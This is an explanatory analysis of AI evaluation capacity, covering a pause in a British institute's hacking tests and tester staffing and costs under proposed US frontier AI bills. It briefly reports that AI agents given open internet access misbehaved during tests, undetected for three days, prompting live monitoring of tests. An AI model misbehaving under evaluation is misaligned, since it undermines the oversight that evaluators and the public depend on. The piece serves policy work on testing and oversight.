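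On 1 October the AI Security Institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. If its riskiest hacking tests were stopped until then, the pause lasted about nine weeks. The institute's 17-day loss of early access to American models began a week before the update. Together, the two interruptions would have restricted British testing of hacking abilities for most of the summer and early autumn.

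A pause like this barely changes the yearly figures. In the running example, about four of the 24 hacking opportunities would fall within the nine weeks, and evaluators would normally have tested one or two of them. But during the pause, the chance that any of those four is tested drops to zero, and a developer that knows this can skip work on its hacking safeguards without risk of being caught by that evaluator. By publishing its report in August, the institute helped other evaluators avoid the same mistake, but it also told developers that some testing had stopped.

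Evaluators commonly gave agents open internet access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The misbehaviour began on 25 July. Nobody had built a system to monitor the tests themselves, and the institute's general security monitoring detected the misbehaviour three days later.

AISI has promised live monitoring, tighter control of internet access and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended. It is also reviewing past tests for similar behaviour. All this takes staff time. If the new precautions added one person-month to each test in the running example, evaluators would need 44 testers instead of 40. That would take an extra 48 person-months a year, whereas stopping the whole team for nine weeks would lose about 83. The precautions would make up for the time they take if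 they prevented one such stoppage every year or two.

More staff at the same institute would not have helped much, because they would have had to stop too. A second evaluator with its own computers and access to models could have continued testing. This is a reason for governments to share testing between countries, even if one large team would be more efficient.

### What the new US bills would require

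Members of Congress have proposed testing on a much larger scale. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

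The table applies the first two bills to the running example, assuming ten person-months per test and full tests in all five risk areas. The SAFE AI Act's total includes the 12 models a year that developers use only internally.

| System | Tests a year | Testers, if models arrive evenly | Testers, if half arrive in one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery at the deterrence threshold | 48 | 40 | 80 |
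| Approval of every release (MONITOR Act) | 120 | 100 | 200 |
| Tests before internal use or release (SAFE AI Act) | 180 | 150 | 300 |

The SAFE AI Act could require even more people. If evaluators had to test each released model twice, before internal use and again before release, they would run 300 tests a year and need 250 testers.

A shortage of testers lowers the chance of a test under a lottery, but under the MONITOR Act, where every release needs approval, it would make developers wait. With 100 testers and 12 releases in one quarter, verifiers could finish testing only six on time and would need the next three quarters to clear the backlog. At $10 million for each week of delay, a developer that waited three months would lose about $130 million even if it had done all its safety work. Verifiers would then face strong pressure to shorten their tests.

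Shorter tests might be enough for deterrence. If evaluators test everything, developers no longer benefit from cutting corners once a test finds one problem in five. If a test could do that in four person-months, 40 testers could handle all 120 tests. But these shorter tests would miss most flaws that arise without corner-cutting, and the public might reasonably expect an approved model to have passed a more thorough check.

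The government would also need staff to check the independent verifiers. Based on the earlier figures for dishonest auditors, a public body would need 20 testers to repeat about 24 of the 120 tests if developers couldn't choose their verifier, and 80 testers to repeat about 96 if they could. These would be in addition to the verifiers' 100 testers.

The SAFE AI Act's 150 testers would come to 25 inside each of the six developers. They would learn how the company worked and could start tests without waiting for access, which might make each test quicker and more revealing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, so support extends beyond the draft's sponsors.

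Resident teams are less flexible than a shared one. If one developer has a busy quarter while another has nothing to test, a shared team can move to the busy one. Evaluators based at one company would first need to learn the other's systems, and the companies might object to them carrying knowledge between rivals. Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would make them less likely to grow too friendly with staff, but would lose some of the benefit of knowing one company well.

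Larger penalties would not reduce the number of testers that either bill requires. The SAFE AI Act's outline includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Doubling the loss from being caught would halve the number of testers a lottery needs, from 40 to 20, but where the law requires a test of every model, evaluators would still have to do them all.

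Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly, but the government would need much of that time to recruit. To have 150 testers ready by then, it would have to hire more than eight a month for a centre that has recently been losing staff.

If a tester costs $400,000 a year, including computing and office space, the US centre's current $10 million would pay for 25 testers and nothing else. Testing under the bills would cost roughly $40 million to $60 million a year for testers alone, whoever employed them. An earlier House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. That amount would cover the testers, but the centre would also have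 to write standards and license the independent verifiers.

A law can also create duties without properly providing for the people who carry them out. A forum post titled *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office* makes this complaint about the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Even a generous authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would have to vote separately to provide the money before the centre could hire anyone.
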